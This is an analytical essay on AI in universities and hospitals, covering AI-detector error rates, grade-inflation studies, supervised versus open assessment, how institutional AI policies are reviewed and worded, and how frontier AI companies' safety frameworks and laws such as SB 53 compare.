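The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that people wrote without AI. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT through the detector Pangram, which flagged one. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran 306 abstracts from 2013–15 through Pangram and its competitor GPTZero, and neither flagged any. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), neither detector flagged any of the 200 human-written texts, which included news articles and Reddit posts.

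Pangram's false-positive rate of one in 5,000 would produce, on average, less than one false flag among the 900 honest students. The base-rate objection to detectors is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023, at least for students who don't use AI at all.

Results also depend on which labels the university counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on applicants' pre-ChatGPT essays, which resemble coursework more than abstracts do. False positives were rare when only the label "AI" counted. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence, its false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

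Many honest students use AI in ways their course allows. To imitate this, Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of each abstract without showing it the rest of the article. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The model rewrote the prose more freely than a grammar checker would, so these rates are probably too high for a student who only corrects spelling. Still, they show that a detector can identify AI wording without being able to determine whether the ideas came from a person or from AI.

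If 300 of the 900 honest students had polished their essays this way with permission, a detector that flagged 38% of those essays would produce 114 false flags. Since it would also produce 80 correct flags, 59% of all flags would be wrong, even if the detector never flagged an unedited essay.

Pangram flagged 27% of unedited theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues warn that detector errors vary by discipline, since scores rise with the share of long and academic words. However, neither Pangram nor the other detector tested flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so writing style alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. Theologians may have used AI more than chemists. A marker with a flagged essay likewise can't be sure whether the flag reflects AI use or writing style.

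Two detectors can also disagree about the same text, so whether a student is accused of using AI could depend on which detector the university uses. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI-written, and GPTZero classed 108 of them as human-written.

Liverpool's guidance also cites 2023 research that found detectors produced more false positives on work by non-native English speakers. Detectors have improved since then, but Karr and colleagues did not test multilingual writers as a group, so the low false-positive rates in their study may not hold for those students.

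### When a new model arrives

A detector's accuracy can change even if nobody alters the detector. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 AI models from three companies, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite about 4,000 abstracts. They trained their own detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites from the model version it was trained on.

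A new model usually comes out before anyone has trained a detector on it. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still caught more than 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 later versions, but detection fell to 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those two models' vocabulary had changed the most. A university whose detector had worked on several new models could therefore wrongly conclude that it would work on the next.

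In the example of 1,000 essays, suppose the number of rule-breakers caught fell from 80 to four while the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%. The detector would flag 13 essays instead of 89, and nine of the 13 flags would be wrong. An integrity office that looked only at the number of flags might think students had become more honest.

Retraining helps but introduces new errors. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors and flagged an abstract if any one of them did, they caught nearly all the AI rewrites but also flagged 12% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on every version flagged under 1% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. They recommend retesting a detector with every model release and including older models, which a detector trained on new ones can miss. Few integrity offices could do this testing themselves.

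### What universities do with the flags

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so a 1% false-positive rate could have meant about 750 wrong flags. Australian Catholic University dropped the same detector in March 2025, after students complained of false accusations. The university dismissed about a quarter of its misconduct referrals in 2024, though a dismissal may only mean that the evidence was too weak.

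Melbourne has kept the detector available to staff. Turnitin warned in its *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) that instructors should not use the percentage as the "sole basis for action". Karr and colleagues would impose penalties only when drafts, revision history and human judgement support the accusation.

Some institutions use detectors for more consequential decisions. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track of its 2026 submissions with the detector Pangram and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of that track, without review. A university should demand stronger evidence than a conference does, because a student with a misconduct finding may lose a degree, while researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. A flag gives the university a reason to talk to the student, but not enough evidence to impose a penalty.

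### How many students cheat

In May 2026, *Science* published the largest survey of undergraduate AI use, by Chirikov and colleagues. More than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities answered it in spring 2024. About two-thirds said they used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users, or about 6% of all respondents, had cheated with it. The share who had cheated was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Students inclined to cheat may use AI more, so these figures don't show that frequent use leads to cheating.

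The researchers used indirect questioning to make it easier for students to answer honestly. But students could report cheating only if they realised they had broken a rule, and in another survey described earlier, 72% of AI users didn't know whether their use complied. Chirikov calls the figures conservative. They are also old, and Chirikov told Kapoor that the survey feels like it is "from a past life already".

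The 9% is a share of students, not of essays. If students who cheated typically did so on one assignment in ten, a far smaller share of essays would break the rule, and a larger share of a detector's flags would be wrong.

### What happened to grades

University records offer a check that doesn't depend on students' honesty. If students hand in AI's work as their own, grades should rise faster in courses that rely on unsupervised assignments than in courses that rely on exams. Three studies have tested this by comparing how grades changed in the two kinds of course after ChatGPT's release, a method called difference-in-differences.

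*Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examined 319 courses with about 507,000 enrolments at a Texas university. Compared with a course that had no writing or coding tasks, a course with only such tasks gained 13 percentage points in its share of A grades and 0.12 in its average grade on a four-point scale. But writing and coding made up 24% of tasks in the average course, which implies a rise of about three percentage points in A grades and 0.03 in the average grade.

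A grades increased mostly in courses where homework counted for more of the grade. If AI had mainly helped students learn, they should have done better in exams too, so this is good evidence that AI did some of the homework.

In *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026) studied about 37,000 students at an Israeli university. They compared courses where AI could do work worth at least 40% of the grade with courses where it could do work worth at most 10%. Grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 more in the first group than in the second, and the probability of failing fell by about 30%. When the researchers matched each course with a similar one, the estimated increase in grades was smaller, and by the second year it was no longer statistically significant.

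Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, 2026) collected records on 72,730 course offerings at a large public university in the American Midwest. Their main analysis used the 38,758 offerings for which they could make the comparison. For each course, they calculated the share of the 2019 grade that came from work done out of the instructor's sight.

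The pandemic complicates this comparison because it had also changed teaching and grading shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Let $\beta_1$ be the extra change in grades since the pre-pandemic years in a course with only unsupervised work, $\beta_2$ the extra change during the pandemic, and $\lambda$ the share of the pandemic change that lasted. Then

$$\text{effect of AI}=\beta_1-\lambda\beta_2.$$

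Zumel Dumlao and colleagues estimated $\beta_1$ at 0.010 grade points and $\beta_2$ at about −0.06. AI raised grades by 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero, if the pandemic's effect had vanished, and by a statistically significant 0.071 if all of it had lasted. They call the effect "non-robust" because it depends on an assumption nobody can check. In either case, they ruled out an average increase above 0.11, less than half the distance from a B to a B+.

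They also put all three studies on roughly the same scale, by comparing courses that AI could affect a lot with courses that it could affect little:

| Study | Extra rise in average grade (four-point scale) | What the researchers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Hausman and colleagues | 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the conversion | AI weakens grades as a signal of ability |
| Chirikov | 0.03 | AI is a new cause of grade inflation |
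| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | −0.02 to 0.05 | No robust effect |

Most of the differences between these estimates are within statistical error. The researchers disagree more about what such an effect means. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues compare it with the 0.3-point gap between neighbouring letter grades and the 0.14 points by which grades at their university had risen anyway. Chirikov emphasises A grades, where a small shift in the average can move many students across a boundary. The Midwestern data are consistent with this, as the estimated rise in A grades was 11 percentage points under one assumption about the pandemic and three under the other.

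Hausman and colleagues point out that the average for a whole course includes students who didn't use AI, so the effect on those who did must be larger. They estimate that effect at 3.5 points out of 100 in the first year.

The studies also differ on whether grades still identify the strongest students. At the Midwestern university, college entrance test scores predicted grades in courses with a lot of unsupervised work about as well as before, relative to other courses. In Israel, students' rankings became less consistent after ChatGPT's release. Employers may care more about this than about the average grade, because they use grades to compare applicants.

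I think the evidence that AI has caused some grade inflation is fairly strong, particularly because of the homework result from Texas, but the inflation is small on average. It is also a poor measure of how many students cheat. An instructor who grades on a curve gives the same number of A grades however many students use AI, and a student can cheat on an essay without getting a better mark than honest work would have earned.

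### Discursive and structural change

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that most universities have responded to AI with discursive changes when they need structural ones. A discursive change only gives instructions about a task, such as a line in the brief that forbids AI. A structural change alters the task itself, for example by adding a ten-minute conversation in which the student defends the essay. Students can ignore the ban, but the examiner will notice if they skip the conversation.

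Corbin and colleagues' main example is the traffic-light scheme, which labels assignments red, amber or green according to how much AI students may use. Real traffic lights work partly because drivers fear cameras, police and other cars. A student who uses AI at home on an essay labelled red has no similar deterrent, so Corbin and colleagues say such schemes create an "enforcement illusion".

Kelly Webb-Davies, who defended structural redesign in a July 2026 essay, compares a no-AI label to a drug trial in which participants are told to take no other medicine and nobody checks whether they do. A large trial can tolerate some noncompliance because it measures an average, but a degree certifies one person, and the result is wrong if that person didn't do the work.

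Instructions probably still have some effect. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, students said they would use AI less under stricter policies, though these were stated intentions and many students lacked information about the rules. A rule that deters half the class is useful for getting students to practise, but much less useful for certifying what each of them can do.

Few instructors seem to have moved to supervised work. At the Midwestern university, unsupervised work made up between 50% and 63% of the median student's grade after ChatGPT's release, mostly above the pre-pandemic level. Hausman and colleagues likewise found that faculty had "barely adjusted".

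### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney's general policy is to change the structure of its assessments. Its *Why feedback matters (and matters more) for open assessments* describes two lanes. Secure assessments are supervised, take place at key points in a degree, and establish whether students have learned what the degree is meant to teach. Open assessments are for learning, and students may use AI in them. About 75% of the university's assessments are open.

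A history student might write three essays with AI allowed, then sit a supervised oral exam on the same material. The marker assesses the reasoning in the essays, regardless of who or what produced it. If the student pasted in a poor AI answer, the feedback explains why it is poor. The oral shows whether the student understands the material. Markers therefore don't need an AI detector for the essays, and students don't have to decide whether AI help with a paragraph counts as editing or writing.

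The final mark is the weak point, because high marks on open work can make up for a failed secure test. Open written and creative work, including presentations, accounts for about 48% of all marks at Sydney. If a course split its marks equally between the two lanes, a student with 90 on the open work and 30 on the secure test would average 60, which could be a comfortable pass. A university that wants a pass to certify ability would have to require a pass in the secure test too.

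Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, similarly advised universities in 2025 that they cannot detect AI use with certainty and should redesign assessment instead. They can secure assessment across a whole degree, secure some of it in every subject, or combine the two.

A detector can stop working as soon as a new model comes out, but the model makes little difference to an oral exam because the examiner controls the conditions in the room. Sydney's approach therefore doesn't depend on knowing what the next model can do.

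### Objections to supervised assessment

Chirikov objects that supervised tests measure only a narrow range of skills. A three-hour exam can't show whether a student can spend a month on a research question, abandon a bad idea and rewrite the result. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues warn that a rushed move to supervised assessment could do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve.

Sydney hasn't put every assessment in an exam hall, though this would be a strong objection if it had. Webb-Davies adds that a secure assessment can be an observed studio task or a live practical, and that students can use AI in it if staff watch how they do so. A student could spend a month on a project and then defend it in person. The defence would show whether the student understands the project but not whether they could have written it alone, so the university still has to watch students write if a degree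 is supposed to certify independent writing.

Supervision also takes staff time. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 200 students takes 50 hours, or 100 with two examiners. Examining a random fifth of the class would take one examiner ten hours, and a student with five such assignments would have a 67% chance of facing at least one oral. Random orals could deter cheating, but they would leave most essays unchecked, so they can't replace a secure assessment that every student takes.

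Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *To Police or to Guide*, interviewed 13 American computer science instructors, some of whom had switched to paper exams. The exams protected the integrity of assessment in the short term, but instructors reported extra work policing AI use and worse relationships with students. Thirteen interviews can't show how common these problems are. Sydney's approach might avoid some of them, since markers of open work don't have to police AI use, but the university would still need people to run the secure tests.

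Supervised tests can also disadvantage disabled students. Someone with a stammer may do badly in an oral exam, and someone with chronic pain may be unable to write by hand for three hours, even if they know the material. A university can offer a choice of formats, extra time or a supervised computer with assistive software, because an assessment in any format is secure if staff control the conditions. Webb-Davies acknowledges that supervised assessment requires this accessibility work. Take-home essays avoid many of these problems, but if the university runs them through a detector, it may be especially likely to flag dyslexic students who have permission to polish sentences with AI.

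## How policies are revised, and which wording survives new capabilities

Most rules about AI eventually need revising, although an oral exam works much the same way after a new model comes out. Institutions have four main ways to arrange revisions. They can set a review date, give the rule an end date, name a review trigger, or leave the decision to people who make it again each term. A review trigger is an event, such as a new version or a measured error rate, that obliges the institution to reconsider a rule or an approval.

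UW Medicine set a review date of September 2028, three years after its AI policy took effect. It can change the policy sooner, but if its staff are too busy to revise it, the 2025 text stays in force. A vendor that replaces its model every six months would release six versions in those three years.

A rule with an end date lapses if nobody renews it. Columbia Law School adopted its current AI policy for the 2026–27 academic year only, and New York's moratorium also lasts one school year. It makes more sense to put end dates on permissions and review dates on prohibitions. If a hospital forgets to renew its approval of a discharge tool, nurses have to write the instructions themselves for a few weeks. But if it forgets to renew a ban on putting patient records into public chatbots, it may permanently lose control of those records.

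Mount Sinai staff must review AI tools for patient care, billing or employment at least quarterly for the first 24 months. After that, a committee can approve less frequent reviews, but there must be at least one a year. A material change to a tool or its use also triggers a review, but the policy doesn't define what counts as material. UNMC is more specific about AI inside software it has already approved. It lists new models, new capabilities and material changes in data sources or autonomy, but says only that these "may require" another review, so somebody still has to decide whether each change needs one.

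Institutions can also react to events without a written trigger. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can log in to websites and carry out tasks there. Thirty-nine days later, just before the autumn term, Brock University in Canada issued its *Guidance to Instructors concerning Agentic AI and Summative Assessment* (2025). The document mentions no formal trigger, so the quick response probably depended on staff who followed the news.

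### How often to review

Frequent reviews cost staff time, and infrequent ones leave outdated rules in force. Suppose a review costs $C$ hours and happens every $T$ months. Changes that make the rule outdated arrive at random, $\lambda$ per month on average, and each does harm worth $h$ hours a month until the next review. The average wait for that review is $T/2$, so

$$\text{cost per month}=\frac{C}{T}+\frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda h}}.$$

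If a review takes 40 hours, an important change arrives every six months, and each outdated rule does as much harm each month as losing 10 hours of work, the best interval between reviews is about seven months. If the harm is ten times greater, as it might be for a tool that affects patients, the best interval is just over two months. With the same review time and rate of change, a three-year interval would be best only if each outdated rule did as much harm each month as losing about 22 minutes of work.

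These inputs are invented, but a rough estimate of the harm is often enough, because a fourfold error changes the best review interval only by a factor of two. Mount Sinai's quarterly reviews for patient care and annual reviews for less sensitive uses fit this reasoning. Moving to annual reviews after 24 months is harder to justify. That schedule suits a device that stays the same, but if the vendor replaces the model in month 25, the hospital has as little experience with the new version as it had with the first one when it arrived.

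A quarterly review can also cover too few drafts to reveal a problem. Suppose staff read 100 drafts each quarter and raise an alarm if they find four or more serious errors. If the error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, they will raise the alarm only 14% of the time. Pooling eight quarters, with an alarm at 14 errors in 800 drafts, would increase the chance of an alarm to nearly three-quarters, but the pooled figure would be meaningful only if the vendor had kept the same model for two years.

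### Deciding afresh each term

American universities mostly leave instructors to revise classroom rules. LaFrance found that 44 of the 50 flagships provide sample syllabus statements. The University of Idaho recommends maintaining guidance instead of writing a specific AI policy. Columbia Law School sets a default that instructors can replace in writing, so a course still has a rule if its instructor never mentions AI.

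St. John Fisher University, a small private university in Rochester, New York, has an unusually good record of how instructors use this freedom. In *From Caution to Adoption*, Sabourin (2026) compared more than 3,300 of its syllabi over five semesters. In 2023–24, each instructor chose a statement that prohibited, permitted or required AI throughout the course. From autumn 2024, instructors could vary the rules by assignment. The percentages below come from Sabourin's counts.

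| Semester | Syllabi | Only prohibit AI | Prohibit it in some work but not all | Require it somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 550 | 57% | Not an option | 3% |
| Spring 2024 | 308 | 52% | Not an option | 3% |
| Autumn 2024 | 804 | 33% | 21% | 5% |
| Spring 2025 | 815 | 34% | 18% | 4% |
| Autumn 2025 | 866 | 22% | 36% | 9% |

Complete bans became much less common, partly because the new format let instructors mix rules. The share fell from 52% to 33% in the format's first semester, then hardly changed for a year. The later drop to 22% is better evidence that instructors changed their minds, because the university had made only a minor addition to its text. Even then, 58% of syllabi prohibited AI in at least some work, about the same as in 2023, so instructors had mostly narrowed their bans.

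The starting figure of 57% may also be too high, because the autumn 2023 total of 550 syllabi seems to exclude the 107 with no AI policy. The three categories already add up to 550. Including the 107 would lower the share with a ban to 48%.

Chirikov (2026) found a similar shift in a much larger study, *How Instructors Regulate AI in College*, which used an AI model to analyse 31,692 syllabi from a Texas university, dating from 2021 to 2025. Rules eased in every field except the arts and humanities, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026). Among policies that mentioned each task, 79% banned AI for drafting or revising, 65% for reasoning and problem-solving, 20% for coding and technical work, and 17% for editing or proofreading. Chatbots are good at all of these tasks, so instructors seem to base their rules more on what they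 want students to practise than on what AI can do.

Delegation lets rules change within a semester or two, but neither study shows that the newer rules are better. Chirikov suggests that bans may not last because they are hard to enforce, but whether students learn more without AI is a separate question. An instructor who relaxes a ban in January may have little evidence beyond an impression of how the autumn term went.

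### Planned adaptive regulation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, call this kind of revision "changing without learning". They describe an alternative, planned adaptive regulation, in which regulators commit in advance to re-evaluating a rule from scratch and systematically collect new evidence for that re-evaluation. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, describes how researchers have since discussed the approach for natural hazards, self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

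Planned adaptation, in which an agency commits in advance to re-evaluate a rule and gathers evidence for doing so, is rare in practice. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for revising rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and only five qualified. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had kept them. Some agencies gathered evidence but didn't revise their rules. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust them.

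The best example of success is the American limit on particulate matter, the fine particles in polluted air. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind its main air-quality standards every five years. Congress later funded ten years of extra research on particulates to inform the coming reviews. Outside scientists checked the agency's summary of the evidence, and separate officials decided whether to recommend a new limit.

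The agency first regulated all suspended particles, because officials worried about visible black smoke. Studies then showed that smaller particles were most strongly associated with illness, so the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. The evidence changed what the rule measured as well as how strict it was. A hospital might similarly start by counting every error in its discharge drafts and later focus on omissions, if those turned out to cause most of the harm.

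The agency often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits. McCray and colleagues still count the programme as a success because the agency had revised the particulate standard three times between 1980 and their study. The lawsuits suggest that a review date works better if somebody outside the institution can enforce it. Patients and students would probably struggle to force a hospital or university to review its AI policy on time.

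In the United Kingdom, many required reviews of regulations happen late or not at all. Government departments generally have a legal duty to review a regulation within five years of introducing it. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025) reports that in 2021 departments were completing only 40% of these reviews on time. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*, the environment department had 56 required reviews, and all 49 that had come due were late or missing.

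The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, notes that departments face no penalty for skipping a review and may prefer not to expose past mistakes. It reports that Australia completes nearly all its reviews on time because the prime minister makes them a priority and officials know the government will publicly name those who are late. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee published a league table in April 2025, but its update a year later was titled *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). Publicly exposing delays may work only if a senior politician cares about the result.

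Completing a review doesn't guarantee that a rule will be revised. The Regulatory Policy Committee complains in *From review to reform* (2026) that reviews too often find a regulation working less well than it should, "and yet nothing changes".

Few AI policies include both parts of planned adaptive regulation, a scheduled review and a plan to collect evidence for it. UW Medicine's policy has a review date but no stated plan to collect evidence. ExcelinEd's *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026), a template for American state laws, requires a state's education department to publish which AI tools schools use and to review the law's effectiveness every "[X amount of time]", which each state would fill in. But that list wouldn't show whether the tools help students.

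Mount Sinai comes closest, because it schedules reviews of each tool's performance and sends the results to the committee that approved the tool. In all five of McCray and colleagues' successful cases, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided on the rule. Mount Sinai partly separates these roles, but the sponsor who asked for the tool carries out the review with the department's leader. A hospital could fix this by having another department check a random sample of outputs.

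### Testing the wording

Institutions will miss some reviews, so a rule's wording may have to last longer than its authors expected. Clauses in AI policies typically refer to a named product, a supposed limit of AI, a task and its stakes, or a measured error rate.

UW Medicine names products in some of its examples of uses that need no review, including Microsoft Office's auto-completion tool and ChatGPT.

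Advice based on AI tools' supposed limits was common in early 2023. Brandeis University's *CTL's Evolving Guidelines for Dealing with chatGPT* (2023) recommended essay topics linked to current events, presumably because ChatGPT couldn't then look up the news. Stanford Law School's *Use of Generative AI Technology*, which is still in force, treats citations to non-existent sources as grounds for presuming that a student used AI.

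Columbia Law School's main prohibition concerns a task. Students may not use AI for the legal analysis that an assignment tests, unless the instructor allows it. New York City Public Schools' bans on AI grading and placement also concern tasks. UW Medicine's signs of elevated risk include examples of the other types: output that patients see (stakes) and an error rate that is unknown or too high (measurement).

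The table shows whether each of these clauses holds under three changes. In the first, a much stronger model replaces the current one. In the second, a vendor adds AI to software the institution has already approved. In the third, AI agents, which can click, type and submit work for a user, start operating in a learning platform or patient record. A clause "holds" if it still gives a sensible instruction, even if it is hard to enforce.

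| Refers to | Clause | Stronger model | AI added to approved software | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | UW Medicine: Office auto-completion needs no review | Weakens, as the feature may write much more | Weakens, as new features may share the name | Weakens, if the feature starts to act |
| Product | UW Medicine: ChatGPT may write content without hospital data | Holds for ChatGPT only | Doesn't apply to other products | Holds, as an agent in the record could access data |
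| Limit | Brandeis University: set essays on current events | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Limit | Stanford Law School: invented citations suggest AI use | Weakens, as models invent fewer | Weakens, if the software supplies real citations | Weakens, if the agent checks its sources |
| Task | Columbia Law School: no AI for the analysis an assignment tests | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Task | New York City Public Schools: no AI grading or placement | Holds | Holds, if staff know about the AI | Holds |
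| Stakes | UW Medicine: review if patients see the output | Holds for new proposals | Weakens, if the tool is already on the approved list | Holds for new proposals |
| Error rate | UW Medicine: review if the rate is unknown or too high | Holds only if a new version counts as a new use | Same problem | Holds, but somebody must define an error |

Product names do little harm as examples. Mount Sinai's policy lists Bard as an example of generative AI. Google had renamed Bard to Gemini a year before the policy took effect, but staff can still tell what the policy covers. St. John Fisher's 2023 syllabus text named five products in its heading, and later versions name none. Names cause more trouble when a policy uses them to grant permission, because a product can gain new abilities without changing its name. UW Medicine reduces this risk by exempting only uses that show none of its 13 signs of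 elevated risk. Office's auto-completion, for example, would lose its exemption if it gained access to patient data.

Clauses that assume AI can't do something hold up worst as the tools improve. Chatbots can now search the web, so assigning an essay about last week's election does little to prevent students from using AI. Brandeis at least dated its guidelines and called them "evolving". Stanford's clause still catches careless students who submit cases invented by weaker tools, but it misses students whose chatbots cite real cases.

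Definitions can also depend on a doubtful idea of how AI works. Mount Sinai defines an AI tool partly as software that "can independently change its own analytical methods". A language model usually stays the same until its developer updates it. A literal reader could therefore argue that the definition excludes many chatbots, even though the policy names ChatGPT elsewhere. Columbia defines AI by what it does with language, and explicitly includes AI built into Grammarly and legal databases.

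Clauses about tasks last longest because a new model doesn't change what a student needs to learn or who could be hurt by a mistake. But they can outlast their justification: New York's ban would still apply even if a future model graded essays more fairly than teachers do. A clause tied to a measured error rate could allow more AI use as the evidence improved. UNMC lets human oversight vary with a tool's risk and performance, but it gives no figure that would justify less oversight.

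UW Medicine's error-rate clause doesn't cover model changes after approval. When a vendor replaces the model, the error rate becomes unknown again, but the tool stays on the approved list, so staff can keep using it without review. The hospital could end an approval 60 days after any model replacement unless the new version had passed the 1,000-draft test described earlier. At five minutes a draft, the test would take about 83 hours.

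### Agents in the learning platform and the patient record

Some rules written before ChatGPT still cover agents. Brock University told users that letting an agent into its learning platform, Brightspace, breaches its IT acceptable-use policy. The version it linked to dates from February 2022 but still applies because it concerns access to the university's systems. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents* similarly covers any AI that can access university networks, view screen content or act for a user, and lists products only as examples.

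These rules are much harder to enforce than to write. An agent can open a quiz, choose answers and submit them, and McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* says that learning platforms currently can't detect this. *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026), from the major platform vendor Blackboard, likewise says that vendors working alone cannot identify or block agents. Brock therefore also advised instructors to give supervised assessments more weight.

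Hospitals have more control because they decide which software can connect to the patient record, but agents make review difficult. UNMC's rule that staff must review output before acting on it works for a draft letter, because a nurse reads the letter before sending it. But an agent that books a scan or changes an appointment by itself acts before anyone reviews its output. A hospital could require staff to confirm each action, though they might tire of the requests and approve them without checking. It could instead limit agents to actions that staff can easily reverse.

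### The costs of adaptability

Rules that change often are harder to follow. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the authorities might soon soften or remove. A student who fails a course in May for something the university permits in September has a reasonable complaint. Frequent changes can also make an institution look weak or unprincipled, which is one reason regulators avoid them. St. John Fisher limited the disruption by revising its text only in the summer, so students had the same wording all academic year.

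Delegation also treats students unevenly. A student whose five courses were drawn at random from St. John Fisher's autumn 2025 syllabi would have a 71% chance of getting at least one that banned AI completely and at least one that didn't. Columbia considers a range of approaches useful preparation for legal practice, where norms also vary. That argument is fair for differences between subjects, but weaker for differences between sections of the same course, where students do the same work for the same credit.

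Deciding locally also takes a lot of staff time. St. John Fisher had 1,020 course sections in autumn 2025. If choosing and explaining the rules took half an hour per section, the work would take 510 hours a term, though instructors who teach several sections of a course could reuse their work. Nine patient-care tools on Mount Sinai's schedule would need 72 reviews in their first two years. If each review took 25 hours, enough to check 300 drafts, the reviews would take 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Regulators told McCray and colleagues that their budgets for writing new rules were already too small to spend on re-examining old ones.

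Triggers seem to take less work because they require it only when something changes, but somebody has to notice the change. American drug regulation long had this weakness. After a drug went on sale, the regulator relied on busy doctors to suspect that the drug had harmed a patient, question their own choice of treatment and file a report. Air safety has a much stronger system. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and also looks for patterns in near misses.

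Schools usually depend on vendors to tell them about changes. F3 Law's *Legal Considerations for AI in Education* (2026) recommends that districts vet existing software again when it gains AI features, and ask for notice if updated terms could include the use of AI. Prince George's County Public Schools in Maryland has put similar terms in a contract. Its *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum* (2025) allows the district to disable AI features, and to reassess a tool's approval if it can't switch them off. Vendors must give advance notice of AI features the district can't switch off. For other new versions with AI, they have up to 60 days after release to notify the district, so students could use a new feature for two months before the district hears about it.

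The contract also may not cover cases where a vendor replaces the model behind an existing feature without releasing a new version of the product. A district or hospital could check for this by having one employee run the same 50 test questions every week. If the answers changed suddenly, the institution would know to test the tool again, though not whether the tool had improved or gotten worse.

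## What carries over to the governance of frontier AI

Schools and hospitals may not know when a vendor has changed its model, but frontier AI companies make those changes themselves. They also write many of the rules for when a new model needs stronger safeguards.

Evidence from schools and hospitals applies to frontier AI companies only by inference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and cited banks, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff. Schools and hospitals are a less obvious match, but they have spent four years writing rules for tools whose failures they couldn't measure, and some of what went wrong could easily happen again with frontier AI.

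### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's own policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further, uses it or releases it. The company identifies a way its models could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and tests whether new models reach it. If a model does, the company might have to filter users' requests or tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

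The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development too. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself.

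Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, led to the *Risk Report* (2026), a written argument published in August. It assesses the risks from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and rates none of these risks above "low".

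A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's August report updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a change isn't suspicious in itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency changed its particulate standard as evidence improved. But outside scientists checked the agency's evidence, and the agency was regulating pollution made by others, while an AI company sets thresholds for its own models.

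The policy's third version made a bigger change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who charges that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a good reason to revise tests, which go out of date, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to stop, because a company needs such a promise most when keeping it would be expensive.

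### What governments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 resembles Tennessee's rule that school districts must adopt an AI policy and report it. Under SB 53, each developer decides most of what its framework contains, though the state can fine it for breaking its own commitments.

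The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable ones. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, define levels of risk, assess models against them and report serious incidents. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out but must still comply with the Act.

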